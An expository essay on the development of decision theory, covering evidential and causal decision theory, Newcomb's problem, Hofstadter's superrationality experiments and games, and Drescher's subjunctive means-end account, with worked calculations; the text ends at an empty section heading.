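# From superrationality to functional decision theory: how each theory grew out of the last

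## Newcomb's problem, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the two standard theories

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among acts when she is unsure what each will lead to. Between 1983 and 2017, five writers developed a family of decision theories about whether an agent may choose an act for the sake of something the act does not cause. They were the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, the computer scientist Gary Drescher, the computer engineer Wei Dai, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit in California. All five answer that she sometimes may, but they disagree about when, and about how she should work out what depends on her choice. Their proposals grew out of an older dispute in philosophy between evidential and causal decision theory, and out of a few thought experiments central to that dispute.

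### Expected utility and dominance

Evidential and causal decision theory share a starting point. The agent gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, for how good she judges it to be. She then weights each utility by a probability and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s if a) × u(a, s)

Here *a* is an act and *s* is a state, one of the ways the world might be. Exactly one state must hold. u(a, s) is the utility of the outcome that act *a* yields in state *s*, and P(s if a) is the probability of *s* supposing the agent does *a*. The sum over all states, written Σₛ, is the act's expected utility, and the agent should take the act with the highest expected utility.

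The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. If she is going to pass, she would rather have had fun than studied (utility 5 against 1), and the same is true if she is going to fail (−2 against −8). Not studying is better in every state, so it is said to *dominate* studying. This is plainly a bad argument for not studying, because studying changes her chance of passing. Suppose she is 90% likely to pass if she studies and 20% likely if she does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

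So dominance is a safe guide only where the states are independent of the acts. "Independent" can mean either that the act is no evidence about the state or that the act has no causal influence on it. In the student's case, the states are not independent of the acts in either sense, so dominance is not a safe guide. Where an act is evidence for a state that it does not influence, dominance applies only if "independent" has the causal meaning.

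### Two readings of "if"

Evidential decision theory (EDT), whose classic statement is Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), reads P(s if a) as an ordinary conditional probability:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

P(s | a) is the probability of *s* and *a* together divided by the probability of *a*, which must not be zero. It is the probability the agent would give to *s* on learning that she had done *a*. In effect, she asks which act would be the best news if she learned that she had done it.

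Causal decision theory (CDT) puts in its place the probability of the state under an intervention:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(Act = a)) × u(a, s)

The *do* operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Soares and Levinstein (2017) adopt it in *Cheating Death in Damascus* as their official version of CDT. Besides her probabilities, the agent needs a causal graph, which is a diagram with a node for each variable and arrows running from causes to effects. To work out do(Act = a), she sets the node "Act" to *a*, cuts the arrows that lead into it, and recomputes the probabilities of everything downstream, leaving all other probabilities unchanged. Writers often call this step surgery on the graph.

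In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco illustrates the difference with a watch. Owning a Rolex is good evidence that I am rich, since mostly rich people buy them, but buying one makes me poorer by its price. Conditional probability tracks the evidence, and intervention tracks the effect of buying.

CDT is older than Pearl's notation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces it to an idea in a 1972 letter from Robert Stalnaker to David Lewis, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed in print in 1978. They used the probability of a subjunctive conditional, "if I were to do *a*, *s* would obtain". Lewis and Brian Skyrms later gave versions without such conditionals, but the formulations normally agree in the cases that follow.

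### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a problem in which the two theories lead to different choices, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if it predicted she would one-box. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent knows all this.

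| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Predictors like this appear throughout the literature, often under the name Omega. All that matters is that they forecast reliably and act on what the agent does or would do.

Let utility be proportional to money. An EDT agent treats her choice as evidence about the forecast:

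- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes one box. A CDT agent intervenes on her act, and the contents of the opaque box are not downstream of it. Whatever probability *p* she gives to the box being full, she gives the same *p* under either act:

- One box: *p* × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

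Taking both is better by $1,000 for every value of *p*, so the predictor's accuracy drops out of the calculation.

Nozick illustrated the appeal of two-boxing by supposing that someone can see into the opaque box from the far side. A friend who could see the contents would tell the agent to take both boxes, whether the opaque one was full or empty. As the textbook points out, she can follow that advice without hearing it, and even if the friend does not exist. One-boxers reply that they are the ones who get the million, though the worth of this reply has long been disputed. It did not persuade Stalnaker (1980), who held that a two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty has no reason to wish she had chosen otherwise, since doing so would have changed "only the fair betting odds, not the facts".

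Readers have never agreed on whether to take one box or both. Nozick went through the letters that followed a *Scientific American* article on the problem and reported the count in Martin Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. Most of the rest thought the set-up impossible or contradictory, and five proposed to cheat.

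Causal decision theory also has an internal difficulty. In *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, Dorst (2013) suggested that the predictor is reliable presumably because its forecast would have matched had the agent chosen differently. But then "if I were to take one box, the million would be there" is true and "if I were to take both, it would be there" is false, so taking one box has the higher expected utility under Gibbard and Harper's formula. Dorst concluded that such conditionals can reflect links that are not causal, which makes them the wrong tool for a causal theory. Pearl's surgery avoids the problem by cutting those links. Hofstadter and his successors questioned whether an agent ought to cut them.

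### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The conflict in Newcomb's problem also arises between two ordinary people, without a science-fiction predictor. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two prisoners in separate cells each choose whether to confess. In the textbook's version, each serves five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight years. In a one-shot game, they choose once, without communicating, and nothing later depends on the choice. Each prisoner cares only about her own sentence.

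The argument for confessing, or "defecting", is again dominance. Confessing cuts a prisoner's sentence from eight years to five if the other confesses, and from one year to nothing if the other stays silent. Both prisoners can reason this way, and if they do, each serves five years instead of the one year each would have served if both had stayed silent.

Suppose the prisoner is 80% confident that the other will choose as she does, because they think alike. EDT's formula gives an expected sentence of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years for silence and 0.8 × 5 = 4 years for confession, so an EDT agent stays silent. A CDT agent confesses, because her choice has no influence on the other prisoner's. With these prison terms, the two theories give different answers when her confidence in a match is above two in three.

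In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. He first changed the payoffs so that each prisoner may take or decline $1,000, and gets $1,000,000 if and only if the *other* declines.

| | Other takes the $1,000 | Other declines |
|---|---|---|
| I take the $1,000 | $1,000 each | I get $1,001,000, other gets $0 |
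| I decline | I get $0, other gets $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 each |

This is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. It differs from Newcomb's problem only in that the million depends on whether the other prisoner declines, rather than on whether the predictor expects me to decline. Lewis argued in steps that this difference is inessential. First, the prediction can come after the choice, as long as the choice cannot affect it. Second, nobody has to make a prediction. It is enough that the million depends on the result of some process that *could* support one. The best such process is simulation, which means putting a replica of the agent in a replica of her predicament and seeing what it does. The replica might be an atom-for-atom copy or a pattern of bits in a computer. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same position, such as the other prisoner.

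Lewis showed that, at these stakes, EDT can recommend declining the money even when the other prisoner is a poor replica of the agent. Let A be the agent's probability that the other takes the money given that she does, and B her probability that the other declines given that she does. Under EDT, declining is worth B × $1,000,000, and taking is worth (1 − A) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Declining wins when A + B exceeds 1.001, so the average of the two only has to exceed 0.5005, slightly better than a coin toss. Below that, both theories favour taking the money, so the Prisoner's Dilemma produces the same conflict as Newcomb's problem only for players who expect, at least slightly, to choose alike.

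Lewis held that it is rational to take the thousand in both problems, and so not to cooperate, however reliable the replica. He called this "ratting" because he thought it rational. He claimed that the two debates are the same, so anyone who one-boxes because the predictor is good should also cooperate with someone sufficiently like herself. He cited Lawrence Davis, who had argued in 1977 for cooperation between players who are alike *because they are both rational*. Hofstadter would later build on this idea.

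### The smoking lesion

Many people would accept EDT if it recommended only one-boxing and cooperation with near-copies. The standard objection concerns cases without a predictor. In an early example from Nozick, a man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills its bearers in their thirties and also inclines them towards scholarship. The son would prefer graduate school to professional baseball, but he takes up baseball because choosing graduate school would be a sign that he has the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the son's choice cannot change who his father is.

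The standard version, which philosophers usually credit to Skyrms (1980), assumes, contrary to fact, that smoking does not cause cancer. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an arterial lesion that makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer, while people without it get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. If smoking is practically proof of the lesion, EDT's formula gives $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, so an EDT agent refrains. A CDT agent smokes, because her chance of cancer is the same either way and she gains the pleasure of smoking. Defenders of EDT reply that an agent who already feels the craving learns nothing more about the lesion by smoking.

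The figures are the same as in Newcomb's problem because, as Gibbard and Harper had noticed, renaming the variables turns one case into the other. The lesion corresponds to the disposition to two-box, and death to the empty box. An EDT agent therefore one-boxes and refrains from smoking, while a CDT agent two-boxes and smokes. Many people would like to one-box *and* smoke because they think a forecast of one's choice differs in kind from a lesion, but neither formula represents that difference.

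### Policies and reflective consistency

A *policy* assigns an act to each possible observation. In Newcomb's problem the agent sees nothing relevant before she chooses, so a policy amounts to an act. If the second box is also transparent, she might see it full or empty, and there are four policies, one of which is "take only the second box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty". A predictor can respond to the whole policy, including what the agent would have done if she had seen something she never sees.

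The other idea is *reflective consistency*, which an agent has if she would not rewrite her own decision procedure given the chance. A CDT agent lacks it. If she were offered a binding pledge to take one box before the predictor makes the forecast, she would accept, because the pledge would cause the million to be there. She would refuse a pledge not to smoke, because it would not change whether she has the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the resulting advice as lopsided, because a CDT agent should stop using CDT for future dilemmas but keep using it for any Newcomb-like problem already under way. Some causal theorists accept this, holding that it can be rational to make oneself into a one-boxer beforehand and still irrational to one-box when the time comes.

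EDT has a similar problem when the agent can look inside the opaque box. She leaves the $1,000 behind while the box is closed, but if she saw inside, she would take both boxes whatever she found. Before looking, she therefore treats learning the contents as bad news. The textbook describes a predictor who exploits this by threatening to reveal the contents unless she pays £100,000, which she should do according to EDT's formula.

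### The steps from 1983 to 2017

Most of these dates come from Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*, which places superrationality in 1985, when Hofstadter's columns came out as a book.

- **1983:** Hofstadter proposes superrationality in his *Scientific American* column.
- **2006:** Drescher publishes *Good and Real*, with its account of subjunctive means-end relations.
- **August 2009:** Dai posts "Towards a New Decision Theory", the first version of updateless decision theory (UDT), on the discussion site LessWrong. Within a week or so Yudkowsky's "Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory" is on the same site.
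- **February 2010:** Dai posts the revision known as UDT 1.1.
- **2010:** Yudkowsky sets out timeless decision theory (TDT) in a full-length paper.
- **March 2017:** Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein introduce functional decision theory (FDT) in *Cheating Death in Damascus*.
- **October 2017:** Yudkowsky and Soares publish the longer statement, *Functional Decision Theory*.

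## Hofstadter's superrationality

The dominance argument implies that a player in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma should defect, whoever the other player is. In *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Hofstadter (1983) wrote that he "simply could not accept" this conclusion, although he could find no obvious flaw in the logic. He then put the dilemma to his friends, with real money at stake, and wrote his next *Scientific American* column about the outcome.

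### The 1983 experiment

In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) reprints the letter he sent to twenty friends. Each was to telephone back with C for "cooperate" or D for "defect", and that one answer would be the friend's move against each of the other nineteen. The magazine would pay the winnings.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| I cooperate | $3 each | I get $0, other gets $5 |
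| I defect | I get $5, other gets $0 | $1 each |

Each player would collect 19 × $3 = $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. If *k* of the other nineteen players cooperate, a player gets 3*k* dollars for cooperating and 5*k* + (19 − *k*) = 4*k* + 19 for defecting, so defecting always earns the player *k* + 19 dollars more. In the letter, Hofstadter told his friends to consult nobody, and to try to collect as much money as possible rather than to beat the others.

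Fourteen defected and six cooperated. The defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15 each. If all twenty had cooperated, each would have got $57.

Most of the defectors Hofstadter quotes gave some form of the dominance argument. David Policansky compared the game to a choice between two buttons, one of which always pays more. Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the decision. He wanted to cooperate but could not justify it, because his choice would not affect anyone else's. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, whose work had shown how well cooperation does in repeated games, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round. Martin Gardner said the problem was like Newcomb's paradox and defected with regret.

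The cooperators did not offer the argument Hofstadter had hoped for either. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather have bought the Brooklyn Bridge than sold it. Charles Brenner did not want an international journal to record him as a defector, and Chris Morgan flipped a coin.

Scott Buresh came closest. He noticed that he was inclined to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, and predicted six or seven cooperators, which was almost exactly right. He then worked out his best reply to that many cooperators and defected. In Hofstadter's view, Buresh had used his own mind as a model of the others until the last step, when he treated his decision as if it were independent of theirs.

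The experiment is weak evidence about what ideally rational players would do. In his letter, Hofstadter described the players as very bright, but he did not say that they would all rely on reasoning alone, or that they all knew this about each other. He later wished he had included a paragraph saying so.

### The symmetry argument

The argument he had expected his friends to find goes as follows.

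1. A valid argument compels everyone who understands it. Otherwise its conclusion would be a matter of preference.
2. So ideal reasoners who face the same situation, and who rely on reasoning alone, will all reach the same answer.
3. Each of them can see this, and so each knows that either everyone will cooperate or everyone will defect.
4. Each player gets $57 if everyone cooperates and $19 if everyone defects. So each should cooperate.

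Hofstadter used an example from arithmetic to show that step 3 doesn't require one player's choice to change the others', as many people think it does. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California each divide 507 by 13. Both get 39, though neither influenced the other. The girl can say in advance that whatever answer she gets, the boy will get it too.

He applied the same thought to choices that other people have already made. If their answers to the division are sealed in envelopes, and you check your own answer and change it from 49 to 39, your belief about their answers changes even though the answers stay the same. Similarly, Hofstadter held that you should cooperate even if the other players' moves are already sealed in envelopes in front of you. Your choice has no effect on their moves, but they have already followed whatever reasoning persuades you now.

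A player might still hope to be the one defector among cooperators. Hofstadter compared this player to a music lover who wants to go to Concert A and hopes a friend with identical taste will go to Concert B and report on it. She values the friend's report because their tastes match, but for the same reason the friend will go to Concert A too.

The comparison with arithmetic has a limit. Step 4 picks cooperation because everyone would be better off with it, but the schoolgirl does not get 39 by asking which answer would be best for everyone. Hofstadter saw part of the difficulty when he called it misleading to say that the players "choose", since they are working out what reason dictates. But if reason dictates cooperation, then "if I defect, everyone defects" is about a case that cannot arise among ideal reasoners, much like "if 507 divided by 13 were 49", and step 4 uses the payoff in that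 case for its comparison. Later writers call such a conditional a *logical counterfactual*, and Hofstadter did not explain how to evaluate one.

Besides being rational, each player must count on the others to be rational, count on them to count on everyone else, and so on. Hofstadter called a group of reasoners related in this way *superrational*. He defined superrational thinkers recursively, as thinkers who take into account that they belong to a group of superrational thinkers. He thought that nobody has to work through the levels one at a time, because a player who sees that the situation is symmetric can go straight to asking which choice would be better if everyone made it.

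Others had published the core of the argument before Hofstadter. Anatol Rapoport, a psychologist and game theorist, argued in *Two-Person Game Theory* (1966) that because the game is symmetric, rational players must choose alike, and that they should therefore choose the better of the two matching outcomes. Davis, whose 1977 paper Lewis had cited, defended his version again in 1985, and *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995) describes it as an attempt to show that rational players should cooperate under certain conditions. Hofstadter added the name, the recursive definition, and an extension to players who randomise.

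### When superrational players should randomise

Suppose two players each cooperate with the same probability *p*, using separate random devices. Both cooperate with probability *p*², both defect with probability (1 − *p*)², and a given player is the only defector with probability *p*(1 − *p*). Each player's expected payoff in dollars is therefore

3*p*² + 0 × *p*(1 − *p*) + 5*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² = 1 + 3*p* − *p*²

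This rises all the way from $1 at *p* = 0 to $3 at *p* = 1, so superrational players cooperate for certain.

With other payoffs they may not. Write R for the reward for mutual cooperation, P for the punishment for mutual defection, T for the temptation (what a lone defector gets) and S for the sucker's payoff (what a lone cooperator gets). The expected payoff is then

E(*p*) = R*p*² + (T + S)*p*(1 − *p*) + P(1 − *p*)²

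At *p* = 1 the slope of this curve is 2R − (T + S). If T + S is greater than 2R, the slope is negative, and both players do better by cooperating with a probability slightly below 1. For example, if the temptation rises from $5 to $10 and the other payoffs stay the same, the expected payoff becomes 1 + 8*p* − 6*p*². It peaks at *p* = 2/3, where it is about $3.67, compared with $3 for certain cooperation.

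The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* calls a dilemma "pure" when no such mixing can improve on full cooperation. In his May column, Hofstadter had included a nearly identical condition in his definition of the game, but for a different reason. He wanted to stop players in a repeated game from profiting by taking turns exploiting each other.

### The Platonia dilemma

Randomising doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, but it is the only thing that helps in another game Hofstadter invented. In this game, a trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers, who cannot contact each other. Each of them may send a telegram. If exactly one arrives, its sender wins a billion dollars. Otherwise nobody wins anything.

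If all twenty reason alike and none of them randomises, they all send or they all abstain, and either way the prize goes unclaimed. So let each send with probability *p*. The chance that exactly one telegram arrives is

20 × *p* × (1 − *p*)¹⁹

Its derivative is 20(1 − *p*)¹⁸(1 − 20*p*), which is zero at *p* = 1/20, so each player should roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if one particular face comes up. Exactly one telegram then arrives with probability (19/20)¹⁹, or about 38%, and each player has a little under a 2% chance of the billion.

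A player whose roll means she should not send a telegram will certainly win nothing if she obeys the die, so she seems to have every reason to send one anyway. Hofstadter replied that a player who would do this never really decided to abide by the die. For people with weaker wills, he imagined a button that rolls the die and then, depending on the result, irrevocably sends the telegram or does not. A superrational player would not need the button, because she would keep to the plan she judged best before the roll even after learning that it would win her nothing.

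### The Luring Lottery

Hofstadter ended the June column by inviting the public to play a similar game. Anyone could enter a lottery by postcard and claim as many entries as they liked by writing down a number. The prize was $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries.

He later estimated that about 10,000 people had read the column carefully enough to think the problem through. If they were all superrational, each would roll a 6,667-sided die and send in a single entry only if one particular face came up. The chance that nobody entered would be about 22%, and the average prize would be nearly $520,000.

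More than 2,000 postcards and letters arrived instead. Of these, 1,133 claimed one entry, 33 claimed a million, nine claimed a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros) and 14 claimed a googolplex (1 followed by a googol of zeros). Some readers filled their cards with nines or factorial signs, and a few used such powerful definitions from mathematical logic that Hofstadter could not tell which number was the largest. With so many entries claimed, the prize was effectively zero.

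Many of the people who claimed a single entry congratulated themselves on cooperating. Hofstadter disagreed, because the prize would have been $100 if all 10,000 readers had done the same. He thought the real cooperators were the readers who had rolled a die, lost, and sent no entry. A few of them wrote to tell him they had done this. Anyone could enter, and one person writing a googolplex was enough to destroy the prize, so no reader had grounds for believing that the others were superrational.

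### Wolf's Dilemma and reverberant doubt

The mathematician Bob Wolf argued for defecting in the original experiment, and when Hofstadter pressed him, he devised his own game. Twenty people from your high school class sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes the button gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000. If even one person pushes, those who held back get nothing.

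Hofstadter thought it obvious that one should not push. Wolf said he would push even if all the other players were logicians.

Nobody in Wolf's Dilemma can gain by exploiting the others. A player who expects nobody else to push the button does best not to push it either, so everyone holding back is a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing only her own. Players push the button because they fear that others will, unlike defectors in the Prisoner's Dilemma, who hope that others will cooperate.

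This fear can reinforce itself, a process Hofstadter called *reverberant doubt*. I begin by thinking that one of the twenty might waver, which makes me waver slightly. But if I am wavering, then probably everyone is, so somebody is now rather likely to push. That gives me a stronger reason to push, and I realise that the others have followed the same reasoning. Quick thinkers may reach the end of this chain of reasoning sooner than slow ones.

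If each of the other nineteen players independently holds back with probability *q*, holding back is worth $1,000 × *q*¹⁹ on average, which is more than the $100 from pushing when *q* is above about 0.886. With a 1% doubt about each person, holding back is still worth about $826, so a small doubt alone is not enough to make a player push. The slide toward pushing happens only if each round of reflection increases the doubt, and Hofstadter described how this might happen but did not show that it must.

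In a grimmer version, each player has a revolver attached to her head. Anyone who pushes the button has a one in ten chance of dying. If *N* people hold back, each of them has a one in *N*² chance. That is 1 in 400 if all twenty hold back, and holding back is safer than pushing if at least four do. Hofstadter suspected that many people would push anyway.

Cooperation should be easier in Wolf's Dilemma than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because restraint is already the best reply to restraint. If players who are slightly unsure of each other can still fail to cooperate there, then the symmetry argument in the Prisoner's Dilemma requires *common knowledge* of superrationality: all the players are superrational, all know it, all know that all know it, and so on.

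### The "fallacy of the twins"

Most game theorists reject the symmetry argument even when they grant common knowledge. The economist Ken Binmore calls it the "fallacy of the twins". If two people had to act alike, as identical twins might if their genes fixed their behaviour, cooperation would be best for them, but they would be in a game with one decision-maker and two possible outcomes, not a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player chooses separately, and all four outcomes are possible. If I conclude that the other player will cooperate, I gain by defecting, so it cannot be rational for both of us to cooperate.

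The best reply is that both unequal outcomes are still in the game, since either player can write down a D. But if the reasoning "she will cooperate, so I gain by defecting" is sound, the other player can follow it as well as I can. Once it has persuaded me, I no longer have grounds to expect her to cooperate.

Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, traces the disagreement to what each side holds fixed. To test for a Nash equilibrium, one asks what a player would get by changing her strategy while the opponent's stays the same. Superrational players instead assume that if they had chosen differently, the opponent would have too. They can assume this without telepathy because both apply the same logic to the same assumptions.

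The reply shows that I cannot expect to outwit someone who reasons exactly as I do, but not that I should cooperate, because two players who both defect have also reasoned alike. To conclude that I should cooperate, I have to compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection as though my reasoning determined which one happens, and Binmore denies that I am entitled to do this.

### Formal versions

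Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018), in *Superrational types*, turned the argument into definitions. Suppose all the players have the same set of actions. An action *a*\* is *superrationally justifiable* if, for every player *i* and every action *a*,

πᵢ(*a*\*, …, *a*\*) ≥ πᵢ(*a*, …, *a*)

where πᵢ is player *i*'s payoff. That is, no player would prefer that everyone did something else instead. At least one such action exists in every *symmetric* game, meaning one in which swapping the players simply swaps their payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is cooperation.

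Superrational players do not always do better than other players. Suppose two players get $1 each if they choose different actions and nothing if they choose the same one. Superrational players get nothing if they don't randomise and average 50 cents each if they both toss a coin, while players at a Nash equilibrium can get $1 each. If two actions are equally good when everyone chooses them, the theory also does not determine which one to pick.

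Tohmé and Viglizzo also modelled what the players believe. A player of "superrational type" is certain that all the others are of her own type and that they will all take the same justifiable action. These beliefs don't guarantee cooperation, because in the Prisoner's Dilemma a player could hold them and still defect to get the $5. To derive cooperation, Tohmé and Viglizzo had to add that the player restricts herself to the action she expects from the others. Binmore disputes this restriction, and the formal model makes it explicit without justifying it.

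Their treatment also fails when players want different things. In the Battle of the Sexes, a couple would rather go out together than apart, but one prefers boxing and the other ballet.

| | Other chooses boxing | Other chooses ballet |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing fan chooses boxing | 2 for the fan, 1 for the other | 0 each |
| Boxing fan chooses ballet | 0 each | 1 for the fan, 2 for the other |

Of the cases in which both make the same choice, the boxing fan likes boxing best and the ballet fan likes ballet best, so no action is superrationally justifiable. Randomising does not help, Tohmé and Viglizzo argued, because the two would want different probabilities. (The probabilities they give, 1/3 and 2/3, are in fact the worst for each player and not the best, but the conclusion stands.)

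The result changes, however, if the actions are labelled "my favourite" and "the other's favourite" instead of "boxing" and "ballet", because the game then becomes symmetric. If both players choose their own favourite with probability *p*, each expects 3*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 1/2. So whether superrationality gives an answer can depend on what counts as doing "the same thing", a question that doesn't arise in Hofstadter's examples.

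Fourny extended the idea to asymmetric games in a different way, for players who do not randomise and are never indifferent between two outcomes. He assumes that the players are rational and predict each other correctly in every possible world, not only the actual one. To find the solution, he works out the most that each player can guarantee herself whatever the other does, eliminates every outcome that gives either player less than her guaranteed amount, and repeats the process on the outcomes that remain.

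In Hofstadter's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee herself $1 by defecting. This eliminates the two outcomes in which someone gets nothing. Of the two that remain, cooperating now guarantees $3, which eliminates mutual defection. The method also works on this asymmetric game from the same paper, where the row player's payoff comes first:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
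| E | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| F | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

The row player can guarantee herself 5 by choosing F, and the column player can guarantee himself 3 by choosing C. Only (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6) give both players at least that much. If only these outcomes are considered, D guarantees the row player 6 and A guarantees the column player 8, which leaves only (6, 8). Both players do better there than at the game's Nash equilibrium, (5, 6).

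Fourny proved that a game has at most one such solution, that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another, and that the solution agrees with Hofstadter's answer in symmetric games. But some games have no such solution, and perfect prediction in every possible world is an even stronger assumption than common knowledge of rationality.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass made a weaker assumption, that players believe everyone is rational and would go on believing it if they themselves acted differently. Such a player rejects a strategy only if its best possible payoff is below the worst possible payoff of some other strategy. Fourny (2017), in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games*, proved that superrational choices always pass this test. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection also passes, so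 these players may cooperate but don't have to.

### Imperfect similarity and predictors

These models came more than thirty years after the column. As Demski points out, Hofstadter never published a full theory and explained his idea through particular examples, all symmetric. He gave no rule for players with different options or interests.

Hofstadter's symmetry argument is meant to rest on shared reasoning, and it doesn't cover players who reason only partly alike. Evidential decision theory (EDT) does cover them. With Hofstadter's payoffs, it recommends cooperating whenever a player is more than 5/7 (about 71%) confident that the other will make the same choice. But EDT treats one player's choice as evidence about the other's, which is open to the usual objections. How alike two reasoners must be for the symmetry argument to apply remained an open problem for every later theory in the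 family.

Hofstadter's argument does not apply to Newcomb's problem, even though Gardner had noticed the resemblance. The predictor does not choose between one box and two, and it has no stake in the money. An agent therefore cannot ask which choice would be best if all the players made it, because she is the only one choosing boxes. Her only connection to the predictor is that it has worked out in advance what she will do.

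## Drescher: acting for what one cannot cause

Hofstadter's argument covers fellow players but not predictors. Gary Drescher looked for a single relation that could link an agent's act both to a prediction of it and to another player's move. He published his account in the book *Good and Real* (2006) and summarised it in a talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009). He started from the older problem of whether anyone can really choose if the future is already fixed.

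### Choice in a deterministic world

Drescher imagined a computer program that simulates a world with intelligent agents. The program specifies the starting conditions and how to calculate everything that happens next, so only one history is possible. One agent has fruit to its right and a cliff to its left. It works out that it would get the fruit if it moved right and would fall if it moved left. It prefers the fruit, so it moves right.

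In Drescher's view, choosing consists only of computing what would be the case if the agent took each act, and selecting an act according to how much the agent wants the result. The agent still chooses even though the outcome was settled in advance, just as someone adding up a list of numbers still does the adding even though the total is already fixed. Clark, in a 2006 review of *Good and Real*, quotes a passage in which Drescher makes the same point about a motor, which still exerts force even if its turning was predetermined.

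The computation isn't futile either. An agent that does it will get what it wants more often than one that moves at random, or one that sees no point in doing anything because the future is fixed. The agent by the cliff never moves left, because it reasons about what would happen if it did.

### The raised hand

The next step in the argument concerns the past. Suppose the universe is deterministic. A complete state of the universe meets condition P if the laws of physics, applied to that state, imply that Drescher's right hand is raised exactly a billion years later.

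Suppose Drescher would like, on a whim, for the universe to have met P a billion years ago. He only has to raise his hand, and it did. If he would rather it had not, he keeps his hand down, and it did not. Drescher used the example to separate three ideas that people usually run together:

- **Changing.** He does not change the past state, which was always what it was. But in a deterministic universe he does not change the future either.
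- **Causing.** He does not cause the past state to meet P, because causes come before their effects.
- **Having a choice about.** The past state would have met P if he raised his hand, and would not have if he didn't. He therefore has as much choice about whether it met P as he has about his hand.

Someone who wanted P to have held, but kept his hand down because "the past can't be changed", would make the fatalist's mistake. When Yudkowsky discussed the example in the comments on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), he described the agent as controlling whether P held. Drescher preferred to say that we have a choice about it, because "control" suggests causing.

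P is more than a reworded fact about the present. If the universe is deterministic, anyone with enough computing power could work out from the old state alone whether it met P, without waiting to see the hand. Newcomb's predictor works in much the same way, but looks only a few minutes ahead.

The example is less effective against causal decision theory (CDT) than against fatalism. A CDT agent ignores the past because her act has no influence on it, not because it is fixed. She thinks the future may be fixed too, and still chooses acts for their effects. The comparison with fatalism does not show that lack of influence is a bad reason to ignore the past.

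### Subjunctive means and ends

Drescher calls the link between the hand and the past state a *subjunctive* relation, after the grammatical mood of "would be". An act is a subjunctive means to an end when the end would be the case if the agent performed the act. Usually this is because the act would cause the end, as with the fruit. The relation holds without causation in the raised-hand example, but Drescher claims it is still a good reason to act.

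Drescher applied the relation to a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor takes a detailed snapshot of the agent and her surroundings, then simulates them faster than real time. The argument for taking only the opaque box has three steps.

1. If I were to take only the opaque box, then the state in the snapshot would have been one that leads, by physical law, to my taking only that box.
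2. If the state was like that, the simulation showed me taking only that box.
3. If the simulation showed that, the million is in the box.

The second and third steps are ordinary cause and effect. Only the first runs backwards in time, and it is the same relation as in the raised-hand case. Anyone who accepts that relation as a reason to raise a hand should therefore also take one box.

Two-boxers often say that Newcomb's problem is rigged to punish rational people, like an exam that gives points only for wrong answers. Drescher replied that the agent, unlike the student in such an exam, knows about the rigging before she chooses and can take it into account.

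Drescher's argument applies even to an agent who has not prepared in advance. Some philosophers recommend cultivating a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes its forecast. Drescher objected that the predictor might have taken its snapshot before the agent was born, and a one-boxer could still expect to do better. He added that unless the disposition removes the agent's later choice, she still needs a reason to act on it when she chooses.

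### When both boxes are transparent

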